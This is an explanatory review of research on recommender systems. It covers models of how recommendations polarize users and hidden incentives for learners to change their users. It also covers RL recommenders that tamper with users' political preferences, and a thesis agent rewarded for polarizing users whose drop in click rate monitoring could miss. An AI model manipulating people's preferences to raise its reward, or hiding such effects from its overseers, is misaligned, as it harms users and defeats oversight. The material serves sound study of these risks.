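| 60° | 41° | 23° | 12° | 0.1° |
| 89° | 88° | 86° | 82° | 3° |
| 91° | 92° | 94° | 98° | 177° |
| 120° | 139° | 157° | 168° | 179.9° |

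The users at 89° and 91° start with almost the same tastes and hardly care about the item, but after ten showings their tastes are almost exactly opposed.

An item and its exact opposite also have the same effect, because q appears twice in the formula and the two sign changes cancel. An argument against a policy therefore moves a supporter further in favour of it, just as an argument for it would. Hązła and colleagues concede that this may look cynical, but they cite an experiment in which social media users often became more extreme after following accounts with opposing views. They acknowledge that their model conflicts with research in which exposure to opposing views reduced polarization.

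### When everyone sees the same content

If a platform repeatedly shows everyone the same item, users who lean toward it converge to it, and those who lean away converge to its opposite. Hązła and colleagues proved that a similar split occurs if everyone sees the same sequence of random items, drawn evenly from all directions. For any number of topics and any positive η, the angle between any two users converges to 0° or 180° with probability 1.

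The proof tracks the angle between two users' preferences. Averaged over the items they might see next, the angle does not change, but it keeps fluctuating unless it is close to 0° or 180°. A bounded quantity that stays constant on average must eventually settle, so the angle ends up near one of those two values. Because its average stays constant, two users who start 60° apart have a one in three chance of ending up with opposite preferences.

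If everyone starts with similar tastes, they may all end up in agreement, leaving one of the two camps empty. These papers count that as a special case of polarization. But if every initial preference is as likely as its opposite, a large population very probably splits roughly in half. The two camps stay opposed, but both keep moving because new items continue to turn everyone's preferences.

The split can also extend to topics that the content never mentions. Hązła and colleagues simulated 500 people with varied opinions on three topics and none on a new product, then showed them an advertisement linking the product to the first topic. In this model, someone with opinions (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), where the last number is for the product, moves to (0.71, 0.66, 0, 0.25) after one showing, and someone at (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) moves to (−0.71, 0.66, 0, −0.25). They now disagree about the product and disagree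 more about the first topic, and they care less about the second topic, on which they agreed. After five showings, the whole population had visibly polarized.

In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) proved that the population still polarizes when the rule is changed so that each item moves users by a fixed amount before rescaling, however much they like or dislike it. The population also polarizes if users move towards people on their side of a random issue and away from those on the other side, provided everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly.

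Gaitonde and colleagues also found an exception. Suppose there are two items, one purely about each of two topics, and a coin toss decides each time which one everyone sees. With η = 1, each showing doubles the user's interest in that topic before rescaling. Two users at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) start at right angles. Once the first item has appeared five more times than the second, they are 4° apart, and if the second item is five ahead, they are 176° apart. Whenever the counts are equal, the users are at right angles again. After many tosses, one item usually has a large lead, so the users are probably close to full agreement or full opposition. But the counts keep returning to a tie, so the users never settle. Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarization. If one item is more likely to be shown than the other, the users do settle.

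### Contact among similar people

A common explanation of polarization is homophily, the tendency of people to interact with others like themselves. Dandekar and colleagues tested it in the standard averaging model, in which each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours'. They measured disagreement by

Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

where x_i is person i's opinion, w_ij is the influence that i and j have on each other, and the sum runs over connected pairs. They proved that averaging never increases this total, even if people listen almost exclusively to others like themselves.

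This measure excludes disagreement between people who have no contact. If all pairs count equally, averaging can increase disagreement in some networks. But averaging can't move anyone's opinion outside the range of opinions that existed at the start.

Dandekar and colleagues then added biased assimilation. A person's opinion x runs from 0 to 1, s is the share of support for position 1 in what the person hears, w is the weight on their own opinion, and b is their bias. The new opinion is

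(wx + x^b s) / (w + x^b s + (1 − x)^b (1 − s))

With w = 1 and balanced evidence (s = 0.5), two unbiased people at 0.7 and 0.3 move closer together, to 0.6 and 0.4. If they are biased, with b = 2, they move apart, to 0.73 and 0.27. If s = 0.6 and b = 2, anyone who starts below 0.4 eventually moves to 0, even though most of the evidence favours 1.

In a simple network of two groups of like-minded people, bias of at least 1 led to polarization. With less bias, the groups either reached consensus or continued to disagree, depending on how much they interacted with each other. Homophily alone did not polarize people, but this result concerns people who influence each other and does not show that all recommenders avoid polarizing their users. Dandekar and colleagues also analyzed three simplified recommendation algorithms. Two pick a random item the user liked and recommend something similar,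 and these polarized only biased users. The third, which recommends the most relevant item, polarized unbiased users too.

### Why pleasing the user is nearly trivial

Dean and Morgenstern added a personalized recommender to the geometric model. Its reward at each step is p · q, the user's liking for the item shown, which is at most 1. Regret is the total shortfall from 1 over all steps. They proved that if the recommender always shows the same item, and the user likes it even slightly at the start, regret never exceeds a fixed limit.

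For the user who starts 60° from the item, the rewards are 0.50, 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and so on. A perfectly matched item would earn 1 at every step, and the shortfalls from that add up to 0.86 over an unlimited number of steps. Detailed knowledge of this user is therefore worth less in total than the reward from a single step with a perfectly matched item.

The recommender therefore only needs to find an item on the user's side. Dean and Morgenstern give a method that uses two items pointing in sufficiently different directions, one that the user likes and one that the user dislikes. The method shows one item for a while and switches permanently to the other if the total response is negative. Showing the disliked item first loses some reward, but the user still likes the other item afterward, because pushing them away from the disliked item keeps them on the other item's side. With noisy responses,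 expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

This recommender can get high ratings by changing users' preferences to fit the item, so high ratings are poor evidence that it identified what they originally liked. If it instead gives each user the closest available item, users with similar preferences all converge to that item and lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

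### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern also considered a recommender that aims to keep preferences unchanged. Its reward is p_t · p_0, the match between the user's current and initial preferences. Repeatedly showing the closest item fails because the user's preferences converge to that item, and the reward continues to fall short at every step.

Recommending a random mixture of items can keep a user near their initial preference, because the items' pulls can cancel out. Suppose two items lie 30° either side of the initial preference, and the recommender shows each half the time. The preference tends towards the direction in which the items have the largest average squared component. This is cos² 30° = 0.75 along the initial preference and 0.25 at right angles to it, so the user stays near the starting point. If the items lie 60° either side, the two values swap and the user drifts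 away. The items are then 120° apart, so a move towards one is also a move away from the other.

With more topics, the initial preference must be a positive combination of the available items, after reversing any that the user dislikes. The mixture also must not rely too heavily on items far from that preference. Dean and Morgenstern show how to check these conditions and choose the probabilities by convex optimization, which computers can do efficiently.

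The user must also become less sensitive over time. With η = 1, showing an item 30° away once moves the user by 14°, so the preference never settles. With η = 0.01, the move is a quarter of a degree. Dean and Morgenstern assume that sensitivity falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, and prove that regret then grows only logarithmically if the mixture is centred on the initial preference. Their simulated runs approached the target, but the proven bound is very loose. With the largest value they allow for one unspecified constant, the bound is uninformative for the example with two items at 30° until the user has seen billions of items.

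This recommender needs much more information about the user than one that maximizes reward. It has to find the exact direction of the user's initial preference, but each item it shows to do this also shifts the user's current preference. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown cover every dimension, noiseless responses are enough to distinguish the initial preference from others close to it. They leave open how to estimate it from noisy responses.

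### Does personalization cause polarization?

In a simple example, a catalogue has items at 0°, 90° and 180°, and four users follow the geometric rule.

| User's starting direction | Final direction if everyone sees the item at 0° | Final direction if each user sees the closest item |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0° | 0° |
| 80° | 0° | 90° |
| 100° | 180° | 90° |
| 170° | 180° | 180° |

Without personalization, the population splits into two camps, with the two middle users on opposite sides. Personalization instead produces three groups, and the two middle users end up in complete agreement. Polarization on a personalized platform therefore does not prove that personalization caused it. The result also depends on the catalogue, since a platform with only two opposite kinds of content would produce two camps either way.

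*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models creators who also adapt, moving towards users who like their content and away from users who don't. It proves that users and creators almost always end up in at most two opposed groups if every creator has some minimum chance of reaching every user and neither users nor creators change too fast. In simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, polarization was fastest when recommendations ignored users' tastes, because creators then faced similar audiences and moved in similar directions.

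Restricting each user to the most relevant creators reduced polarization. Lin and colleagues measured polarization by the average absolute dot product between creators, which is 1 when all creators are identical or opposite. After 1,000 steps, the score was 1.00 with all 50 creators available, 0.50 with the ten most relevant, and 0.27 with only one, which is about the score for creators pointing in random directions. This personalization preserved differences across the population by putting each user in a filter bubble. With ten or fewer creators available, each user saw almost no variety.

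Models with other preference dynamics give the opposite result. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) add a social network to Lin and colleagues' model. However, their users average what they see with their friends' opinions and their own, and nothing repels them. In that model, a recommender that closely matches users' opinions increases clustering. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), content that matches users' opinions drives them to extremes, and occasional contrasting content moderates them.

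*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model of Opinion* (2026) compares both assumptions in one model. If people only move closer to what they see, a platform that ignores opinions brings divided groups closer together, while one that favours similar opinions keeps them divided. If people also move away from distant opinions, contact between the groups drives them further apart. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) also finds it difficult to draw general conclusions about personalization, because the outcome depends on both the algorithm and how opinions change.

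The evidence that disliked content repels people is weak. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) describes two studies by Takács and colleagues (2016) designed to detect repulsion among sociology students. In the first, 108 students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100, saw a rating that supposedly came from another participant, and revised their own. In the second, the researchers paired real participants and in some rounds tried to induce dislike, for example by telling students that their partner studied a different subject. They found no reliable movement away from the other person's opinion, even when participants strongly disagreed with that person or disliked them.

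Without repulsion, the two camps in the geometric model would not be stable. When a user likes an item, a user with opposite preferences dislikes it. The first user would move towards the item while the second stayed still, so the angle between them would shrink. Users with identical preferences would still move together, so their agreement would last.

Repulsion might exist but be weaker than attraction. In *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) studied people who influence each other directly by the geometric rule, with attraction and repulsion equally strong. Alidou and colleagues extended an earlier proof from two topics to any number of topics, showing that these people always polarize unless they start in groups whose opinions are exactly at right angles. They left open how large the two camps would be if attraction were stronger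 than repulsion.

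## Hidden incentives to change the users

In most of the models so far, a recommender changes its users only as a side effect of its recommendations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a training process would favour recommenders because they change users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing who visits (covariate shift) or what a given visitor wants (concept shift).

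A recommender's accuracy can rise because its users become easier to predict, even if it gets no better at predicting the audience it started with. Suppose a news site predicts 80% of sports fans' clicks and 40% of general readers' clicks, and each group makes half the visits. Its overall accuracy is 60%. If general readers drift away until sports fans make 80% of the visits, accuracy rises to 72%. It rises by the same amount if the general readers stay but their tastes narrow until the site can predict 64% of their clicks.

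*Performative Prediction* (2023) separates these routes to a good score. Let D(φ) be the population under the current model φ, and D(θ) the population that a new model θ would bring about. The new model's error after deployment is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the error on existing users, which a system reduces by learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from changing the users, which the paper calls steering. In the news example, the error on existing users is 40%, and steering subtracts 12 percentage points. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that a firm that fits its model to historical data minimizes only the first term, while a firm that optimizes results after deployment trades off both terms. Either firm's model may change its users, but only the second firm's training rewards the model for doing so.

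Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent. Training a recommender on immediate responses is a common way to hide the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out when the incentive stays hidden.

### A test of short-sightedness

In the main test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives its reward at each step.

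| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the immediate reward but takes a full point off the next one. Always cooperating therefore yields 0 per step, and always defecting yields −0.5. Cooperation here stands for changing the users, which lowers the immediate reward but makes later steps easier. A learner meant to maximize only its immediate reward should defect, so it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

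The basic learner has one adjustable number, its chance of defecting. It is trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes well-rewarded moves more likely. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, the weight on later rewards, to zero. The current move cannot change the previous one, and whatever the previous move was, defecting earns more immediate reward than cooperating. These learners almost always passed the test.

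In a companion test that uses ordinary prediction, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. Basic learners passed this test too.

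### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects the learners. This is a form of meta-learning, which uses machine learning to improve a learning algorithm. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, and the outer loop scored it only on its reward at the last step of the interval.

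With large populations, these learners often failed both tests. The reward table shows how selection on a single step's reward can favour cooperation. The averages below are for learners with a fixed chance of cooperating.

| Chance of cooperating | Average reward when defecting | Average reward when cooperating | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
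| 90% | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Each learner would earn half a point more on the current step by defecting. But the learner that cooperates most has the best overall average, because it usually benefits from having cooperated on the previous step. REINFORCE pushes each learner towards defection because it compares that learner's own possible moves. Population-based training instead compares learners with each other and copies those that cooperate more, since they have better averages.

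Failure was more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. Failure occurred even with selection at every step, so the outer loop can favour cooperation without adding up rewards over time.

Adding up rewards over time can also reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon caused the cooperation.

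### Failures without an outer loop

Q-learning, another standard method, sometimes failed the test by itself. This version keeps an average of the immediate rewards that followed each move. It usually picks the move with the higher average, but picks at random 10% of the time. It keeps no record of the previous move and ignores later rewards.

The averages can mislead because the learner tends to repeat its last action. Most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. An occasional defection after cooperation earns +0.5 and raises the average for defecting. If the learner then switches to defection, the repeated penalties lower that average until it switches back.

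In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07, and in the other 20 it learned to defect. In three of the first five runs, the learner failed by cooperating around 80–90% of the time. The failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, they had set the previous move to "cooperate" at the start and given the learner one invented memory of being penalized for defecting after a defection. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

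### Rotating the learners

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates in one copy has moved to another by the next step, so a different learner gets the benefit.

If a learner cooperates with probability q, and the previous learner in its current copy cooperated with probability q′, its expected reward is

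q′ − q/2 − 1/2

Without rotation, q′ equals q, so the reward rises with the learner's own cooperation. Rotation makes q′ belong to another learner, so cooperating only lowers the learner's own score. Rotation works only if there are more copies than steps in the selection interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop scores it.

Rotation reduced cooperation to near the basic learners' level in both tests, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because repeated copying fills a small population with near-identical learners, so a cooperative learner often takes over from another cooperative one.

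### A news recommender that can change its audience

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g_x, which determines how often it visits, and a vector of interests W_x. The model picks the next visitor's type by softmax selection on loyalty, with τ = 1. A neural network predicts which article the visitor will click, and the site chooses its top article ŷ at random according to those predictions. After the visit,

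g_x increases by α₁W_{x,ŷ}

W_{x,ŷ} increases by α₂, and the model rescales W_x to length one

with α₁ = 0.03 and α₂ = 0.003. Users who see something they like visit more often, and users who see something they dislike visit less. Interest in the topic shown always rises, whether or not the user clicks, and the rescaling weakens the user's other interests. The site can therefore gain accuracy by keeping users who are easy to predict or by making users easier to predict.

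Both kinds of change are built into the simulation, and the experiment tested whether selection increases them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the same initial audience, and repeated the experiment 20 times. In one version, population-based training selected the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, while in the other, all 20 learned without selection.

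Selection made the recommenders more accurate. It also made the mix of visitors change faster, and users' interests change both faster and more in total. The audience typically narrowed to a single user type within a few hundred steps. These results held as long as the user types started out about equally common and α₁ was larger than α₂.

Greater accuracy alone could explain the extra change, since an accurate recommender shows people the same favourite topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two versions at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change only when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change when accuracy was low. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

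The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the published equations, in which users choose articles by applying the same softmax rule to their interests. With ten articles and an interest vector of length one, no article can have more than about a 24% chance of a click. Either the code scaled interests differently or "accuracy" means something other than the share of clicks predicted. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a real recommender would have to be.

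For a cleaner test, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran a version of the environment with 100 random seeds. They kept population-based training throughout but changed how it scored the recommenders. One variant scored each recommender as though users still had their initial interests, so changing those interests brought no advantage in selection. They derived this approach from causal influence diagrams, which trace the routes by which an agent's actions affect its reward.

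Users' interests drifted less under the new scoring. Both versions had an outer loop and similar accuracy, so this is better evidence that selection had favoured changing users. But interests still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. The remaining drift comes from the assumption that people always become more interested in what they see.

Rotation did not work well in this environment. Krueger and colleagues found that it mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and did not significantly affect the amount of change when there was selection. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, rotation reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it eventually made recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

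Unlike in the game, the copies also drift apart after starting with the same users, so a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. More fundamentally, cooperation in the game lowers the immediate reward, so learners stop cooperating once rotation removes the later benefit. A news recommender faces no such trade-off, because showing people their favourite topic is the accurate choice now and also strengthens their interest in it. Hiding the later benefit therefore gives the recommender no reason to do anything else.

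### Recommenders tuned on long-term metrics

Platforms also use outer loops, in which engineers try several versions of a recommender on live users and keep the one that does best. Some companies are now automating this work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language models propose changes to the video-ranking model, including to the reward it learns from. A fast loop tests the proposals on recorded data, then a slow loop runs the best ones on live users and compares them on long-term business metrics. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other systems that use language models to improve recommenders in a closed loop.

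The YouTube system can run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers do the work. In one case, it tuned four reward settings in two weeks using only live results, which raised the main metric for that part of the site by 0.21% and the metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05%. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

YouTube's system has the structure that Krueger and colleagues warn about, because the outer loop selects versions of the recommender based on results that the recommender helps to cause. If a version changes its users so that it is easier to keep them watching, its metrics can improve even if it serves their original tastes no better. The published metrics do not show whether an improvement came from changing users or from serving their existing tastes better, so they are not evidence that YouTube's system changes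 preferences.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect than in the simulation. Krueger and colleagues note that population-based training has more control than most forms of meta-learning because it copies a learner's trained weights directly. YouTube's outer loop instead selects designs and trains new models from them. Its feedback is noisy and takes days or weeks to arrive, whereas the simulated outer loop intervenes every ten steps.

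The design of the live test also affects the incentive to change users. If each user stays with one version for months, any change in that user counts towards the version's score. If the platform randomly reassigns users every day, all the versions share the effects of past changes, much as rotated learners do. Daily reassignment hides the incentive, but it also prevents the platform from noticing that a version is gradually driving people away.

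Google's experience with search advertising shows why a company might want to measure such changes. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured changes in people's general willingness to interact with ads. Their study, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that this willingness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. According to a later blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google found that showing fewer ads earned less at first but more in the long run, and it cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%. In this case, a metric that included changes in users favoured a less intrusive product. This effect is missing from a simulation that selects only for prediction accuracy, because a recommender there never loses by making its users more predictable.

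## User tampering by reinforcement learning

Krueger and colleagues' basic learners ignored later rewards, so an incentive to change users could emerge only as a by-product of training or selection. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards by design. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021; final version 2023), Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that this can lead to user tampering, in which a long-horizon recommender changes a user's preferences because that raises its later reward. They define the problem formally and produce it in a small simulation.

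### Planning ahead for clicks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. For a recommender, they are:

- the state, which is the system's record of the user, such as what it has shown and what the user clicked;
- the action, which is the next item it shows;
- the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action;
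- the reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise;
- the discount factor γ, which sets the weight on later rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, the recommender maximizes only the immediate reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh used γ = 0.999, so a click 29 steps later counts 97% as much as a click now.

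Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and continuing as well as possible afterwards. If the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the estimate changes by

α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose an article has an estimated value of 5, the user ignores it, and the best action in the next state has a value of 8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the article's value rises to 5.3 although it earned no click. With γ = 0, it would fall to 4.5. A long-horizon recommender can therefore learn to show articles that people ignore, if those articles lead to more clicks later.

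### The path through hidden preferences

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, and circles are all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable affects another, and a dashed arrow into a decision marks information available to the agent when it makes that decision.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to identify instrumental control incentives, which exist when an agent can influence its reward through another variable. In their example, a post affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinion. To isolate the effect through opinion, they ask how often the user would click on a default post if a different post had changed the user's opinion. If the user normally clicks on the default post 40% of the time but would click on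 it 42% of the time with the changed opinion, the difference of two percentage points is due entirely to the change in opinion.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have such an incentive only if the diagram contains a path from its decision through the variable to its reward. Such a path shows that the incentive is possible, but not that it exists in a particular case, because arrows don't specify the size or direction of an effect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that a recommender could have this incentive because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

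Evans and Kasirzadeh applied this analysis to recommendation over many steps. They point out that the system's record does not fully describe the user. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable, θ, for the user's preferences, which gives the path

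recommendation → θ → later clicks on record → later reward

No redesign of the record can remove this path, because a recommender can't plan ahead without information about how the user has responded.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some step, meaning that it can affect them and that doing so in some direction would raise its expected reward. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy chooses a different action from the one it would have learned if recommendations did not affect preferences.

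The second definition covers more than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose users tire of a topic they see too often, and a recommender learns to vary the topics. By this definition it exploits user tampering, because it would have shown the favourite topic every time if preferences never changed. A myopic recommender can also meet the definition by responding to a change in preferences that it did not plan. For example, if earlier articles happen to have strengthened a user's taste for left-wing content, it may learn to show left-wing content where it would otherwise have chosen something else.

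They also argue that a commercially viable recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning can hardly avoid making tampering learnable. They reason that platforms will measure success by engagement and that planning requires a record of it, so the path through θ will remain. This argument is incomplete because, by their own definition, tampering is learnable only if some change in preferences would also raise the reward, and that depends on the users. The 2020 paper also proposed a way to keep a click-based reward without this incentive, by rewarding clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.

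User tampering resembles reward function tampering, in which an agent changes the parameters that determine its own reward, as when a game-playing program learns to make each point count double. A recommender that tampers with a user still receives a reward of 1 per click, but it changes how often the user clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore describe user tampering as a form of transition tampering. The distinction matters because some proposed remedies for reward function tampering require that the hidden parameters have no direct effect on the next state, but a user's preferences directly affect it by determining what the user clicks on.

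### Three political sources

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It records only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. There are five types of user.

| User | Chance of clicking left-wing articles | Centrist articles | Right-wing articles |
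|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Preferences change by a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. The reverse happens for right-wing users. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped the chance at 75% because they considered it unrealistic for users to click on everything from one side. The rule applies whether or not the user clicks on the opposing article, and it has no effect on centrist users.

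The recommender was trained by Q-learning, with a randomly chosen user type in each episode, then evaluated over 10,000 episodes for each type. With left-wing users, the learned policy showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which these users now preferred more strongly. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

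Evans and Kasirzadeh take the second phase as evidence that the recommender tampered with the user by exploiting the polarization rule, although their definition of tampering calls for a comparison with a recommender trained without the rule. The inference is reasonable, because without the rule, showing right-wing articles to someone already identified as left-wing would only lose clicks. The centrist user provides a partial check, because the rule gives the recommender nothing to exploit there, and the recommender made recommendations in proportion to that user's initial preferences.

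The three phases also appeared with four types of user absent from training. Two were more extreme than the original users, with a 50% chance of clicking on an article from their own side and a 5% chance of clicking on any other. The other two liked centrist articles even less than those from the opposing side. This is a modest test of generalization, because the new users followed the same polarization rule and the recommender receives only click counts, which often look the same for new and original users.

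### How much the tampering earned

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for ten steps, then always shows the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They consider this result more concerning, because training repeatedly led to tampering even though other policies would have earned about as much reward.

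The published equations show why the rewards were so close. The table gives the expected number of clicks from a strong-left user, with the polarization factor fixed at its average of 1.055.

| Sequence of 30 recommendations | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 |
| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 |
| 4 left-wing and 4 centrist, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 |
| 4 left-wing and 4 centrist, then 7 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.4 |
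| 10 at random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |

The second row is the best possible sequence for a recommender that already knows the user's type, and it gets 23% more clicks than showing left-wing articles throughout. The fourth row approximates the learned policy. After eight steps of profiling, it is best to show seven right-wing articles, but this adds only 0.6 clicks compared with the third row because profiling uses up much of the time in which a stronger taste could produce more clicks.

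The last row approximates the baseline, assuming the baseline correctly identifies the user's favourite source. The baseline does not plan to change users' preferences, but about three of its ten random articles are right-wing, which raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 48%. If preferences were fixed, it would get only 10 clicks. Part of its reward comes from the same polarization rule, so it is a poor measure of how much reward a recommender could get without changing users.

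Whether tampering pays also depends on the number of recommendations. If a user clicks on their favourite source with probability q and on the opposing source with probability q′, one opposing article at the start of h recommendations pays off if it strengthens the favourite taste by a proportion greater than

(q − q′) / (q(h − 1))

ignoring discounting and the 75% limit. For the strong-left user, this threshold is 2.6% with 30 recommendations and less than 0.1% with 1,000. The simulated average of 5.5% is comfortably above both. Over a long enough period, even a very weak effect is worth exploiting in principle, but a weak effect is also harder for the recommender to detect among noisy clicks.

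Evans and Kasirzadeh chose basic Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, because it provably converges to the optimal policy. This guarantee holds only if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The click counts in this state leave out the order of events, which matters because the user's preferences change during the episode. The learned policy may therefore not be optimal.

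The polarization rule is the largest limitation. Evans and Kasirzadeh based it on the social media experiment that Hązła and colleagues also cited, and they say that it does not simulate polarization accurately. If opposing articles had weakened users' existing tastes, the recommender would have had no incentive to show them. The simulation establishes that Q-learning can find and use a way of changing users that increases its reward when one exists, but not that one exists for real people.

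Evans and Kasirzadeh expect the problem to extend beyond politics. For example, a recommender might learn to show basketball posts because people who become interested in basketball are more likely to click on a certain drinks advertisement. This strategy requires an interest that recommendations can create and that later leads to clicks, but it doesn't require opposing content to polarize anyone.

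### Deep reinforcement learning and a richer user

Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), explored a related idea with more complicated users. Sparr tested whether a recommender could learn to polarize people if its designer rewarded it for doing so. He used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, and gave it the user's last 100 recommendations and clicks.

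Each user has a political belief u between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each article has a bias c on the same scale. With d = c − u, an article moves the user's belief in proportion to

d(1 − d²)

so articles less than 1 away attract the user, and articles further away repel them. For a user at 0.2, an article at 0.7 and an article at −0.9 both push the belief to the right. The size of the shift also depends on the user's engagement, which starts at zero and rises with each click, so a recommender must first win clicks before it can change anyone. Users who see too many articles they don't want may leave.

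Sparr trained three agents that differed in which clicks earned a reward, and ran a random recommender and a hand-written baseline. The baseline explored for 25 steps, then showed the category with the highest click rate. He tested each on 1,000 users for up to 500 recommendations.

| Agent | Clicks that earn a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not trained | 17% | 100% |
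| Baseline | Not trained | 61% | 20% |
| No manipulation | All | 60% | 15% |
| Polarization | Far-left and far-right articles only | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarization | Centrist, lean-left and lean-right articles only | 51% | 23% |

The polarization agent moved most users to one extreme or the other. It first showed moderate users articles close to their own views, which raised their engagement, and then switched to more extreme ones. It sometimes showed far-left articles to users who leaned right. It was least successful with users near the centre, almost half of whom quit.

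Sparr regards the lower click rates of the polarization and depolarization agents as a strong argument against deploying them. However, the polarization agent's click rate is only one or two percentage points lower, so a platform that monitored only clicks and departures could easily miss a change that had pushed most of its users to the extremes.

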